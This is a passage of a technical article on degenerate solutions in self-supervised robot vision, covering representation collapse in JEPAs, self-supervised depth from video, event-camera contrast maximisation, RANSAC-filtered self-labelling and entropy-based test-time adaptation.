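The proof assumes unlimited data and all possible directions. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested ordinary batches by searching for sets of 256 representations that the penalty would accept even though they used only some of the 64 dimensions. The penalty accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90 per cent of those confined to 32. With 256 dimensions, it accepted a batch in which three quarters of the dimensions had collapsed.

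Adding more directions did not help, and they traced this to chance variation. When a batch is confined to 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance differs slightly between directions, and these differences have a variance of about 0.010. In a batch of 256, chance alone produces about 0.008, which hides most of the effect. In a batch of 1,024, chance produces only about 0.002, and the test rejected the collapsed batches. LeJEPA therefore reliably rules out a constant, but not partial collapse at practical batch sizes.

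Das and Chaudhari also dispute the choice of an isotropic Gaussian as the target. Different crops of an ambiguous image give less consistent results, and the prediction term favours shorter representations for such images. In an isotropic Gaussian, length must be independent of direction, so the two terms of the cost conflict. A replacement that drops this requirement matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and ended 1.8 percentage points higher. The length of a representation was also a good sign of whether an image was unlike the training images. A robot could calculate this length without labels, but it would not be an independent check, because it comes from the encoder being judged.

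### What a varied representation may contain

All these remedies make the representation vary, but it may vary with something useless. Suppose the scalar example has a second input, a number *b* that is new in each video but constant within it, like a wallpaper pattern. An encoder that can keep only one number, with variance 1, has a loss of 0.19 if it keeps *x* and zero if it keeps *b*, so it keeps *b*.

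Sobal and colleagues prove this for VICReg. If each video's background is random noise that stays fixed from frame to frame, the encoder can copy some of the noise values, and the prediction error is zero. These values differ enough between videos to avoid the variance penalty, and they are independent of one another, so the covariance penalty is also zero. The same solution is optimal for contrastive learning. It would also satisfy LeJEPA's penalty, because copied Gaussian noise already has LeJEPA's target distribution.

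To test this, the researchers trained encoders on a million short sequences in which a dot moved over a background. They used labelled examples to train a linear readout of the dot's position. Without a distracting background, every method worked. When the background changed at every frame, the JEPA encoders left it out and encoded the dot's position well. When the background stayed fixed within each sequence, they failed to encode the position, even after the researchers had tuned the settings separately for each noise level. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image still encoded the position with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times the dot's brightness.

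When an encoder had to work out each action from the images before and after it, as the curious agents of Haber and colleagues did, it found the dot in every case. But it learns only about what the agent's actions affect, as a further experiment with three dots confirmed. Sobal and colleagues also suggest feeding the encoder the differences between frames, which removes a fixed background but also anything useful that stands still. They suspect similar failures would occur outside toy images, for instance in a driving system that represents slow-moving clouds and neglects other traffic.

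*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) summarises several newer experiments that point the same way. A JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. In another experiment, a small pattern that researchers had added to the images took up most of the representation when it stayed fixed, but disappeared when it changed at random. In a third, a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward, but the representation barely encoded it. Ignoring what is unpredictable would keep a curious robot from fixating on a noisy television, but it can also make the robot miss a traffic light.

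Levy and colleagues argue that a light could survive if it helps predict something else. By their analysis, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features *S* whose current values *Y*ₜ(*S*) give the most information about their own next values:

*I*(*Y*ₜ(*S*); *Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*))

The regulariser fixes the capacity, and only sets with that capacity are candidates. The quantity is the one-step predictive information that Zahedi and colleagues added to their robots' rewards.

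Suppose a representation has room for two bits. It could record a traffic light that turns red or green at random and a cyclist whose next move depends only on the light's current colour. Together these score 1 bit, because the light predicts the cyclist but nothing predicts the light. Without the cyclist, the light would add nothing to the score. Two bits of unchanging wallpaper score 2 bits, so they replace both the light and the cyclist.

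In experiments with artificial image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to recover as it became more useful for predicting other features. They could strengthen a feature indirectly by training the encoder to retain a second feature whose current value helps predict the first. Their theory also suggests that giving the predictor a robot's actions favours features the robot can influence. That would help the robot represent a cup on a table more than a car approaching from the side.

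### Colour fringes as a shortcut

An encoder can also exploit a regularity in the images that nobody had noticed. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on pairs of patches from the same photograph to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. They reasoned that doing this well would require recognising objects and how their parts fit together.

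The researchers left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random so that the network couldn't follow lines and textures from one patch to the next. But the network found another shortcut. A camera lens bends different colours by different amounts, which produces faint coloured fringes that vary across the picture. The network could use these fringes to estimate where in the photograph each patch had come from, so it could answer without recognising anything.

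The researchers noticed this when they found that some patches the network represented as similar came from the same part of different photographs and had nothing else in common. They then removed colour information during training, for example by replacing two of the three colour channels with noise. The same property of lenses helped the simulated eyes described earlier to find the right focus, so the fringes that served as a shortcut here can be a useful cue for another purpose. Nothing in the puzzle's score alone would have led a robot to stop using them.

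### Robots that plan with predicted representations

The V-JEPA 2 encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden patches. Its training used a blocked gradient and a slowly updated copy of the encoder to prevent collapse. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on top of it, which takes a robot's actions into account, using less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm. Because the encoder is frozen, it cannot collapse during this stage or after deployment, when an encoder that keeps adapting still could.

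The arm receives a picture of the desired result. The program tries many movements in the predictor and looks for those whose predicted representation is closest to that of the picture. The arm carries out the first movement, then the program takes a new image and plans again. The researchers tested this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

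| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Cosmos, which predicts images instead of representations, was also tested in one laboratory. It took four minutes to plan each action, while the system that predicts representations took 16 seconds. Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing either object, but both systems grasped the box in 20 per cent of attempts.

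The results show that the representation contains a good deal of information about where objects are, but the robot also relied on human help. People made the training videos by driving the arm by remote control. They also supplied the goal pictures, including two intermediate ones for picking and placing, and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The intermediate pictures may be why the arm did better at placing a cup than at merely grasping one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

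The planner also can't account for anything the encoder leaves out. If the representation contained the arm but not the cup, an empty gripper in the right place would match the goal picture perfectly.

Systems from 2026 use similar representations in several ways, and their scores depend heavily on the task:

- **Touch.** *Touch-JEPA* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the encoder, as a baseline. A planner based on it succeeded in 27 of 50 scenes that involved grasping and lifting an object, and in 23 of 50 in a second task. A planner whose representation had also learned about touch managed 43 and 42. This suggests that representations learned from video alone miss some of what matters when a gripper makes contact.
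- **Demonstrations on video.** In *JEPA-ICL* (2026), the robot watches a person do the task first. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at tasks from its training, 12 percentage points more than the next best system.
- **Household tasks.** The pretrained version of *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) put a can in a drawer in 86 per cent of attempts, but a potato in a microwave in only 38 per cent.
- **Real fruit.** *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of about 50 per cent at picking up a banana, from ten trials.

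*RoboJEPA* (2026) extends the planning approach to models with up to 8 billion parameters. It produces a goal picture by running the arm through a pre-programmed motion and placing the object in position by hand.

### Who decides whether the representation is good

Success at a task is an independent check, but people choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

The other common test uses labels. Assran and colleagues froze their encoder, trained a small network on its output with labelled examples and measured the accuracy. The best version averaged 88.2 per cent over six collections of images and videos, which included diving, hand gestures and everyday objects. They used this average to choose the size of the encoder, the length of training and the videos. They also filtered the largest video collection to resemble several labelled ones, which raised the average by 1.4 percentage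 points. Labels therefore helped to determine which encoder they kept, although the cost function used none.

A labeled test also covers only what someone thought to label. Sobal and colleagues knew to look for the dot, so they discovered that their encoders had lost it.

Balestriero and LeCun claim that LeJEPA needs no labels here because its training loss predicts accuracy. Across many training runs, the rank correlation between the two was about 85 per cent. It rose to nearly 99 per cent when they divided the loss by *λ*^0.4, where *λ* is the weight of the distribution penalty. This would help a robot that had to choose among its own encoders. But they found the exponent 0.4 by comparing losses with labelled accuracy, so calibrating the measure required labels. In Das and Chaudhari's tests, accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 percentage points with *λ*. A low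 loss would also be misleading in a room with fixed wallpaper, where copying the wallpaper gives the lowest loss.

### Structure in raw sensor readings

A robot with no trained encoder has no learned representation that can collapse, and some researchers have looked for structure in the sensor readings instead. In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) asked how an agent that knows nothing about space could find out that space exists. Their answer, which goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, is that the agent can cancel some changes in its readings by moving. If an object shifts left, the agent can restore the old readings by shifting its sensor left too, but no movement will restore them if the object changes colour.

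A simulated arm with an eye-like sensor used such cancellations to build an internal map of its sensor's positions, including which positions are neighbours and how regularly they are spaced. The agent has to compare the actual readings, because comparing the outputs of a constant encoder would make it seem that the agent had cancelled every change.

In *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System*, Warutumo and wa Maina (2025) tried something simpler, simulating a two-wheeled robot with 16 distance sensors and a compass in an empty square arena with 10-metre sides. The robot's perceptual space is the set of all its sensor readings, with similar readings close together. This space is a distorted version of the arena, in which straight lines become curves and an even grid is stretched and squeezed. When the sensors were noisy, similar readings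 often came from places far apart.

The researchers then sorted readings made at about the same compass heading into clusters, which matched the four walls. They used k-means, which minimises the distance between each reading and the centre of its cluster. This cost function also has a degenerate solution, because it falls to zero when every reading has its own cluster. They therefore looked for the point where adding more clusters barely reduced the cost, and chose four.

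The paper reports no test of its claim that the robot navigates successfully in its distorted space. The robot picked random wheel speeds every five seconds throughout the experiment and never used the clusters to navigate. Knowing which wall is nearest would help a robot find its way, but the researchers matched the clusters to the walls themselves, using a record of the robot's true positions that its sensors did not provide.

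## Depth and motion estimated from a robot's own cameras

Learned representations can collapse because nothing outside the encoder determines what their numbers mean. But a robot can check its estimated distances against its own video, because the distance to a wall determines how far the wall's image shifts when the camera moves. Training cannot change the video to make this check easier. Some wrong distances still pass the check perfectly, though, and the estimates for some moving objects fail it even when they are correct.

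### Warping one frame into the next

Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, trained two networks on unlabelled driving video. The first network receives a single frame and estimates the depth of every pixel, meaning its distance from the camera. The second receives neighbouring frames and estimates how the camera moved between them. Neither network gets a measured distance or camera position. The program uses their estimates as follows:

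1. It places each pixel of the current frame in space at its estimated depth.
2. It uses the estimated camera motion to calculate where that point should appear in a neighbouring frame.
3. It copies the colour it finds there, and so rebuilds the current frame out of the neighbour's pixels.
4. It compares the rebuilt frame with the real one.

The difference is the photometric loss. In its simplest form it is

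*L* = Σₚ |*I*(*p*) − *Î*(*p*)|

where *I* is the real frame, *Î* the rebuilt one and *p* runs over the pixels. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce it.

If the camera moves sideways, the calculation in step 2 is simple:

image shift = focal length × sideways movement / depth

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves 1 m sideways between frames, so a post 10 m away shifts by 50 pixels in the image. If the network estimates a depth of 12.5 m, the program copies the colour from only 40 pixels away, where it finds the background instead of the post, and the loss rises. The network can learn depth from video without labels because wrong depths usually lead to wrong colours.

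The loss can't correct depth estimates on a blank white wall, because every depth leads to another white pixel and the loss is always zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that wrong geometry can "cheat" in scenes without texture. They argue that a network that did so would fail badly on more varied scenes, so training on a lot of video should rule it out. That is a good argument against errors that only some scenes allow, but it doesn't cover errors that fit every scene equally well or that the same kind of object causes repeatedly.

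### Why the scale stays unknown

The first kind of error concerns the scale of the whole scene. The post could be 10 m away and the camera could have moved 1 m, or both distances could be twice as large:

500 × 1 m / 10 m = 50 pixels

500 × 2 m / 20 m = 50 pixels

The system estimates both depth and movement, so it can multiply both by the same factor, whatever that factor is, without changing the loss. For example, a toy car filming a perfect scale model of a street would record the same video as a real car in the real street.

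Depths are still useful when their scale is unknown. If a robot has just moved 1 unit towards a wall that is now 10 units away, ten more such moves will take it there, however long a unit is. But the unit has to stay the same, and a photometric loss computed on short clips does not force the network to use the same unit from one clip to the next. *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth and Ego-motion Learning from Monocular Video* (2019) therefore adds a term to the cost that penalises geometric disagreement between the depth maps of consecutive frames.

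The usual test of these systems hides errors in scale. Researchers compare the estimated depths with measurements from a laser scanner on the car, but first they multiply each depth map by whatever factor makes its median match the laser's. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, point out that a system whose scale fluctuates wildly from image to image would score no worse under this procedure. They also tested several systems with a single factor for all images. The average relative error (an estimate of 11 m for an object 10 m away is off by 10 per cent) then rose from 9.0 to 10.9 per cent for their own system, Monodepth2, and from 17.6 to 25.8 per cent for that of Zhou and colleagues. This factor also came from the laser, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

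The free scale also lets the system reduce another part of its cost function. Most of these systems include a smoothness term, which penalises differences in inverse depth (1 divided by the depth) between neighbouring pixels. If two neighbours have inverse depths of 0.10 and 0.08, the difference is 0.02. Halving both inverse depths reduces the difference to 0.01, and the photometric loss stays the same as long as the estimated camera movement doubles. The system could therefore keep shrinking the inverse depths without learning anything about the scene, much as an encoder can shrink its representation. Monodepth2 prevents this by dividing the inverse depths by their average. In the example, halving also reduces the average from 0.09 to 0.045, so the difference after division is 0.22 either way.

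The robot needs at least one length from another source to estimate depth in metres. If its wheels have measured a movement of 1 m, a shift of 50 pixels must correspond to a depth of 10 m. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration, can supply the same kind of information. *MonoPP* (2024) gets metric scale for cars from planar-parallax geometry, which describes how points in the image move relative to a flat surface such as the road.

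### Objects that move with the camera

The photometric loss assumes that only the camera moves. Suppose the camera moves 1 m sideways while another robot, 10 m away, moves 1 m in the same direction. The other robot's image does not shift, which according to the formula is possible only at infinite depth, so the network gets zero loss for estimating that depth. If it estimated the correct 10 m, the program would copy the wrong colours from 50 pixels away, and the loss would be high.

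Other movements cause smaller errors. The table shows what the loss favours for an object that is really 10 m away:

| Object's movement while the camera moves 1 m | Image shift | Depth with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m in the same direction | 0 pixels | Infinite |
| 0.5 m in the same direction | 25 pixels | 20 m |
| None | 50 pixels | 10 m |
| 1 m in the opposite direction | 100 pixels | 5 m |

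On the road, the object that most often moves with the camera is a car driving ahead at the same speed. Systems trained on such video produce depth maps with "holes" of infinite depth where the cars should be. In practice, the networks have a maximum depth, 100 units in Monodepth2, and they place the car there. *DeFeat-Net* (2020) attributes the holes to the fact that distant regions usually change less from frame to frame. The depth network receives only one image at a time, so it cannot tell whether a car is moving. If most cars in the training video moved with the camera, the network may learn to place anything that looks like a car far away, including a parked car in the robot's path.

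A camera that stops moving causes a related problem. If nothing else moves either, every shift is zero, and once the second network estimates zero movement, every depth gives a perfect score. A robot that trained on this loss while choosing its own movements could minimise it by staying still, like the robots of Der and Liebscher. Systems that learn from recordings cannot choose their movements, but the recordings include stops at traffic lights. Zhou and colleagues left out sequences in which the image moved by less than one pixel on average.

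### Masks and second cameras

Because the problem comes from particular pixels, one remedy is to leave them out of the loss. Zhou and colleagues trained another network to give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well the warping should work there. This created a new degenerate solution, because the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every pixel a weight of 0. To prevent this, they added a regulariser that rewards weights close to 1.

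Monodepth2 calculates its mask with a fixed rule. For each pixel, it compares the error after warping the neighbouring frame with the error from using that frame unwarped, and keeps the pixel only if warping gives the lower error. A car that moves with the camera looks the same in both frames, so the unwarped frame already gives a low error there and the program drops those pixels. When the camera stops, the program can drop the whole frame.

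This masked loss has a degenerate solution too. If the network put everything at infinite depth, warping would change nothing, every pixel would fail the test and the loss would be zero. Gradient descent does not move toward this solution because the rule gives each pixel only 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the network's weights almost never switches a pixel off. The gradient therefore does not favor switching pixels off, whereas it does with the continuous pixel weights used by Zhou and colleagues.

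Godard and colleagues tested both masks, as well as training with a pair of cameras, on KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings:

| Version of Monodepth2 | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Video, no mask | 12.0% |
| Video, learned mask of Zhou and colleagues | 12.3% |
| Video, fixed rule | 11.5% |
| Pairs of images from two cameras | 10.9% |
| Video and pairs of images | 10.6% |

The learned mask was worse than no mask. The fixed rule lowered the average error only slightly, partly because cars that move with the camera cover a small part of most images, but it reduced the error by 18 per cent on a measure that gives large errors more weight. Average error is a poor guide for a robot, because a hole in the depth map matters most when it is directly ahead.

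Labels reduced Monodepth2's error more than the mask did. The network's encoder started from weights trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Without this pretraining, the error of the version with the fixed rule rose from 11.5 to 13.2 per cent.

A second camera solves both problems. The two cameras take their pictures at the same moment, so nothing can move between the two pictures, and the known distance between the cameras sets the scale. The two-camera results in the table did not need the laser's correction factor, so their advantage is larger than it looks. But someone has to measure the distance between the cameras, and a mistake in that measurement does not raise the loss. If the cameras are really 0.45 m apart, an object at 10 m shifts by 22.5 pixels. A program set to 0.5 m then calculates the object's distance as 500 × 0.5 / 22.5, or 11.1 m, and the colours still match perfectly.

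The masking rule also misses most of the errors in the earlier table. An oncoming car moves in the image, so warping with a depth that is too small gives a lower error than not warping, and the rule keeps the car's pixels. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Perception* (2021) addressed this gap with a second mask for pixels with unusual errors. *Depth Prediction Without the Sensors* (2018) instead estimates each object's own motion. Godard and colleagues note that it uses ready-made outlines of known kinds of objects to do this. Its error on KITTI was 14.1 per cent.

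### Depth from video in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems keep the photometric loss and mostly improve the networks and the masks. *JEPADepth* (2026) also predicts hidden representations, as in a JEPA, but still masks unchanged pixels and divides the inverse depth by its average.

*UM-Depth* (2025) describes moving objects as a major source of error. It finds them by comparing the optical flow, which is each pixel's movement as tracked in the image, with the movement that the estimated depth and camera motion would produce if the scene were rigid. Where the two differ, something has probably moved. But the comparison relies on depths from an already trained network. If a moving car's image stays still and that network has put the car at infinite depth, the predicted movement is also zero, so the two estimates agree and the comparison misses the car.

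In *Towards Robust Driving Perception*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present FlexDepth, which uses a different warning sign, the change in estimated depth during training. They found that these estimates stay fairly constant for static backgrounds but fluctuate for moving objects. After a first round of training, they compare the network's depth maps from early and late in that round. They treat regions where the change exceeds a threshold as moving, then retrain the depth network with the resulting mask. The second round reduced the error on KITTI from 10.0 to 9.3 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for Monodepth2.

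On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with more traffic, FlexDepth's error was 9.1 per cent for moving regions and 8.5 per cent for static ones. ProDepth, an earlier system that uses two frames, had errors of 11.5 and 9.2 per cent. The infinite-depth problem therefore seems much less serious than it was, at least in street scenes like those used for training. However, the mask depends on the network changing its estimates, so it would miss an object that the network got wrong in the same way throughout.

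FlexDepth also compares well with Depth Anything V2, a much larger model trained with supervision on a huge collection of images. With the same alignment to the true depths, FlexDepth had an error of 6.3 per cent on KITTI and the larger model 7.0 per cent, but only FlexDepth had trained on KITTI's own recordings. Zhu and colleagues say their system is of limited use indoors, where textures are irregular and nearby objects hide one another. When they test it, they still use the true depths to correct the scale of the estimates for each image, as Zhou and colleagues did nine years earlier.

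### Event cameras and sharp images

A robot can also estimate motion with an event camera, but the cost function for this method fails more dramatically. Each pixel works separately and produces a signal, called an event, only when its brightness has changed by a set amount. The event records the pixel's position, the time to within about a microsecond, and whether the brightness rose or fell. These cameras use little power and cope with fast movement and extreme lighting.

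An edge moving across the image triggers events along its path. A program can estimate the motion by guessing it, moving every event back to where its edge would have been at a common reference time, and counting how many events land on each pixel. If the guess is right, events from the same edge land together and form a sharp picture. Contrast maximisation searches for the guess that gives the sharpest picture, with sharpness usually measured by the variance of the counts.

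Suppose four edges each cross five pixels and trigger one event at each, which gives 20 events on a strip of 20 pixels:

| How the program moves the events | Events per pixel | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 on every pixel | 0 |
| By the true motion | 5 on each of four pixels, 0 elsewhere | 4 |
| All onto one pixel | 20 on one pixel, 0 elsewhere | 19 |

The true motion scores better than no motion, but piling all the events onto one pixel scores almost five times higher and produces a picture of only a dot. Shiba, Aoki and Gallego (2022), in *Event Collapse in Contrast Maximization Frameworks*, call this event collapse. Different inputs end up in the same place, as they do when a learned encoder collapses, but event collapse doesn't require any learning. It can happen while a program fits a single number to a fraction of a second of data.

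### Which motion models allow collapse

A program can collapse the events only if its motion model, the set of motions it is allowed to guess, includes one that brings them together. Researchers had expected this to happen only with complicated models. Shiba and colleagues show that the number of adjustable values is not what matters:

| Motion model | Adjustable values | Can events collapse? |
|---|---|---|
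| Zooming in or out | 1 | Yes |
| Shifting the whole image | 2 | No |
| Rotating the camera | 3 | No |
| A robot on a flat floor with its camera pointing straight up or down | 3 | No |
| Shifting, rotating and zooming | 4 | Yes |
| A separate motion for every pixel | 2 per pixel | Yes |

Shifting the image moves all simultaneous events by the same amount, so events that start 10 pixels apart stay 10 pixels apart. Rotating the camera stretches the image in places, but only slightly over a short time. Zooming out, however, brings every event closer to the centre.

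The zoom model moves an event at position *x*, measured from the centre of the image, to

*x*′ = (1 − *th*)*x*

where *t* is the event's time on a scale from 0 to 1 and *h* is the value to find. A car that drives forward needs this model, because everything in view spreads outwards from the centre and the program has to pull the later events back in. With *h* = 0.05, it moves the last event from 100 pixels to 95, which might be correct. With *h* = 0.95, it moves the event to 5 pixels, along with everything else from that moment. The variance has a small peak near the true motion and a much higher one at collapse, so a more thorough search is more likely to find the wrong answer.

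An engineer could avoid the problem by allowing only shifts and rotations. That would be enough for a floor robot whose camera points at the ceiling, but a robot with a forward-facing camera also needs zooming. The engineer could instead start the search close to the right answer or supply the depth from another sensor, but these workarounds require knowledge that the robot may not have.

### Penalising collapse

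Shiba and colleagues add a regulariser to the cost, which becomes −(sharpness) + *λ* × (penalty), where *λ* sets the penalty's strength. They propose two penalties. One uses the divergence of the motion, which measures how strongly the events' paths converge or spread out and equals −2*h* in the zoom model. The other uses the change in area of a small image patch, which shrinks to (1 − *th*)² of its original area. Neither penalty applies to mild contraction within the limits they set, such as at *h* = 0.05, where the divergence is −0.1 and a patch keeps at least 90 per cent of its area. At *h* = 0.95, the divergence is −1.9 and the last patches keep only 0.25 per cent.

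They tested the penalties on ten seconds of driving, using the zoom model. Sharpness is relative to the events as recorded, and the error is the average distance between the estimated and true motion of a pixel:

| | Error | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| True motion, calculated with a laser scanner | – | 1.05 |
| Assuming that nothing moves | 4.85 pixels | 1.00 |
| Contrast maximisation alone | 89.34 pixels | 1.90 |
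| With the divergence penalty | 4.00 pixels | 1.12 |
| With the area penalty | 4.47 pixels | 1.08 |
| With both penalties | 3.30 pixels | 1.20 |

Without a penalty, the program found a picture far sharper than the true motion could produce, and its estimates were off by about 89 pixels in an image 346 pixels wide. The penalties prevented this. In a separate test with a rotating camera, where collapse cannot happen, they barely changed the accuracy.

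Shiba and colleagues report that their penalties reduce the error by more than 90 per cent on average relative to the collapsed results, but compared with assuming that nothing moves, the gain is small or absent. With the four-value model, every regularised version had a larger error than that assumption, with errors from 5.14 to 8.13 pixels. The four-value model includes the zoom model as a special case, so it could have done at least as well as the zoom model. On a second set of driving recordings, assuming no motion gave an error of 5.84 pixels, and the zoom model with both penalties gave 6.06. Shiba and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the simplicity of the models, which cannot describe a real street. That is probably part of the reason, but the regularised pictures were also still sharper than the true motion would make them, so wrong answers still scored better on the cost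 function than the right one.

Someone also has to choose a *λ* large enough to keep the events from collapsing but small enough that the penalty doesn't outweigh the data. The researchers used values of 2 and 5 for the two penalties on the first recordings, and 50 and 100 on the second. A robot that moved from one setting to the other would need some way other than measuring sharpness to detect that its old values no longer worked. *A Fast Geometric Regularizer to Mitigate Event Collapse in the Contrast Maximization* (2022) followed a few months later with a penalty designed to take less computation.

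### Labels filtered by agreement

A robot can also try to discard its own mistakes before learning from them, instead of penalising known failures. *Self-supervised Geometric Perception* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a common problem in robotics, working out how a camera or scanner moved between two views. A network describes each small part of a view with a list of numbers, and the program matches parts with similar descriptions. Many matches are wrong. With older, hand-designed descriptions of 3D scans, it is not unusual for more than 95 per cent of matches to be wrong.

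The method repeats two steps. A "teacher" estimates the motion between each pair of views from the current matches, and a "student" network then trains on these estimates as if they were true labels. In the first round the teacher uses hand-designed descriptions, so the method never needs true labels. An optional "verifier" discards estimates that look unreliable.

The teacher is a decades-old procedure called RANSAC. For 3D scans, it picks three matches at random, calculates the motion that fits them and counts how many other matches fit that motion to within 7 cm. It repeats this up to 10,000 times and keeps the motion that fits the most matches. This works because correct matches all fit the same motion, while wrong matches usually fit different ones. If 30 per cent of the matches are correct, about 2.7 per cent of the random triples contain only correct matches, or about 270 in 10,000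 attempts. If only 5 per cent are correct, the expected number is about one.

This also protects the system from the simplest kind of collapse, in which the network describes every part of a scene identically. Its matches would then be arbitrary, and hardly any would fit a common motion.

On indoor 3D scans, the trained network and RANSAC together found the right motion for 90.8 per cent of test pairs, close to the 91.1 per cent for the same network trained with true labels. The hand-designed descriptions reached 78.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues also report 91.4 per cent for the best of their ten rounds, but they chose that round by its test score, which a robot could not do.

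Further experiments showed that RANSAC, rather than the verifier, did the filtering. Without the verifier, the final result was 90.6 per cent, practically the same as with it. Yang and colleagues then kept the verifier but replaced RANSAC with a method that fits all the matches at once, including the wrong ones. More than 80 per cent of the labels the verifier accepted were now wrong. The network got worse with each round, and its test score fell below 30 per cent, even though the test still used RANSAC. The verifier accepted a motion if at least 10 per cent of the points in the two scans ended up close together. Two scans of a room can easily meet this condition in the wrong position, for instance if their floors overlap.

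### Errors that agree with one another

RANSAC removes inconsistent errors but can't remove errors that support the same wrong motion. The experiments with ordinary photographs suggest that such errors occur. The verifier in those experiments accepted a label only if there were more than 100 matches and over 10 per cent of them fitted the estimated motion. Between the first and last rounds, the share of labels it accepted rose from 65 to 90 per cent, while the share of accepted labels with the right direction of movement fell from 62 to 54 per cent.

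The system still gained correct labels overall because it accepted so many more labels. But by the end, nearly half of the labels it learned from had the wrong direction. The system could not detect this, because the researchers needed true labels to calculate these shares. The verifier is not an independent check, because the agreement it measures depends on the descriptions being trained. Photographs also provide a weaker test than 3D scans, because a given camera motion determines only a line on which the matching point must lie, so a match in the wrong place along that line still fits.

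The network tolerated these errors fairly well. It found the right rotation for 51 per cent of the most difficult test pairs, compared with 40 per cent for the hand-designed descriptions and 53 per cent for training with true labels. Label errors may largely cancel out during training if they point in many different directions, but they would not if they were all wrong in the same way.

A robot with its own gripper in view could produce such labels. Suppose 60 matches lie on the gripper, which moves with the camera, and 40 lie on the room. The gripper's matches are all consistent with a stationary camera. RANSAC chooses the motion with the most support, so it returns "no movement", and 60 per cent support is easily enough to pass the verifier. The student then trains to find more matches of this kind. The same mistake in depth estimation affects only the car that moves with the camera, but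 here it would corrupt the estimate for the whole scene.

For future work, Yang and colleagues suggest a verifier based on cycle consistency. If a robot estimates its movement from view A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, the three movements should add up to zero. This check would catch many isolated errors, such as estimating 3 m, 5 m and −7 m when the correct movements are 3 m, 4 m and −7 m. It would miss a wrong scale, because doubling the correct movements to 6 m, 8 m and −14 m still gives a sum of zero. Three estimates of "no movement" would also pass, even if the robot had moved. A wheel sensor would reveal both mistakes, provided the wheels were not slipping.

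## Vision that keeps adapting after deployment

After training, a robot will still meet images unlike those it learned from. When dusk falls, rain starts or sand wears down the lens, its network can miss doors it recognised that morning. Nobody labels the new images, so the robot must adjust its network using only the images themselves. Engineers call this test-time adaptation, and the most common method is to make the network more confident in its own answers.

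### Confidence in place of labels

A network that sorts images into classes gives each class *c* a probability *p*_c. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measured the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ_c *p*_c log *p*_c

and adjusted the network by gradient descent to make *H* smaller. If the network gives an image a 60 per cent chance of showing a door and a 40 per cent chance of showing a chair, the entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 99 per cent and 1 per cent it is 0.06. The right answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a network that is 99 per cent sure of "door" scores 0.06 even if it is looking at a chair.

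Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted images, a network's more confident predictions were more often correct, and that heavier corruption raised the entropy of its predictions. Confidence is therefore a fair proxy for accuracy at first, which is a reason to try training a network to be confident, though that training can make confidence a poor guide to accuracy.

Wang and colleagues knew that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They tried to prevent this by adjusting weights shared across a whole batch of images, so that each change has to suit all of them. But a network can still reach zero entropy on the whole batch by labeling every image "door" with complete certainty.

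They also limited what could change. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which process each channel *x* of the signal as

*x*′ = *γ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*

where *μ* and *σ* are the channel's average and spread. Tent recalculates *μ* and *σ* for each batch and trains only *γ* and *β*, which make up less than 1 per cent of the weights. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, this gave an error of 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for recalculating *μ* and *σ* alone.

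With digits, Tent's effect depended on how accurate the network was at the start. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers, Tent cut the error on handwritten digits from 18.2 to 10.0 per cent. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it raised the error on house numbers from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

### How confidence can make a small bias larger

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a network gives each image a score *s*, positive for "chair" and negative for "door", and the probability of "chair" is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). The slope of the entropy with respect to the score is −*s* *p*(1 − *p*), so gradient descent to reduce entropy pushes positive scores up and negative scores down. Now suppose haze adds 0.5 to every score, and the program can adjust only an offset shared by all images. The batch contains one chair and one door.

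| Scores without haze | Scores with haze | Probability of the right answer | Slope of total entropy | Effect of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | +3.5 and −2.5 | 97% and 92% | +0.08 | Offset shrinks |
| +1 and −1 | +1.5 and −0.5 | 82% and 62% | −0.11 | Offset grows |

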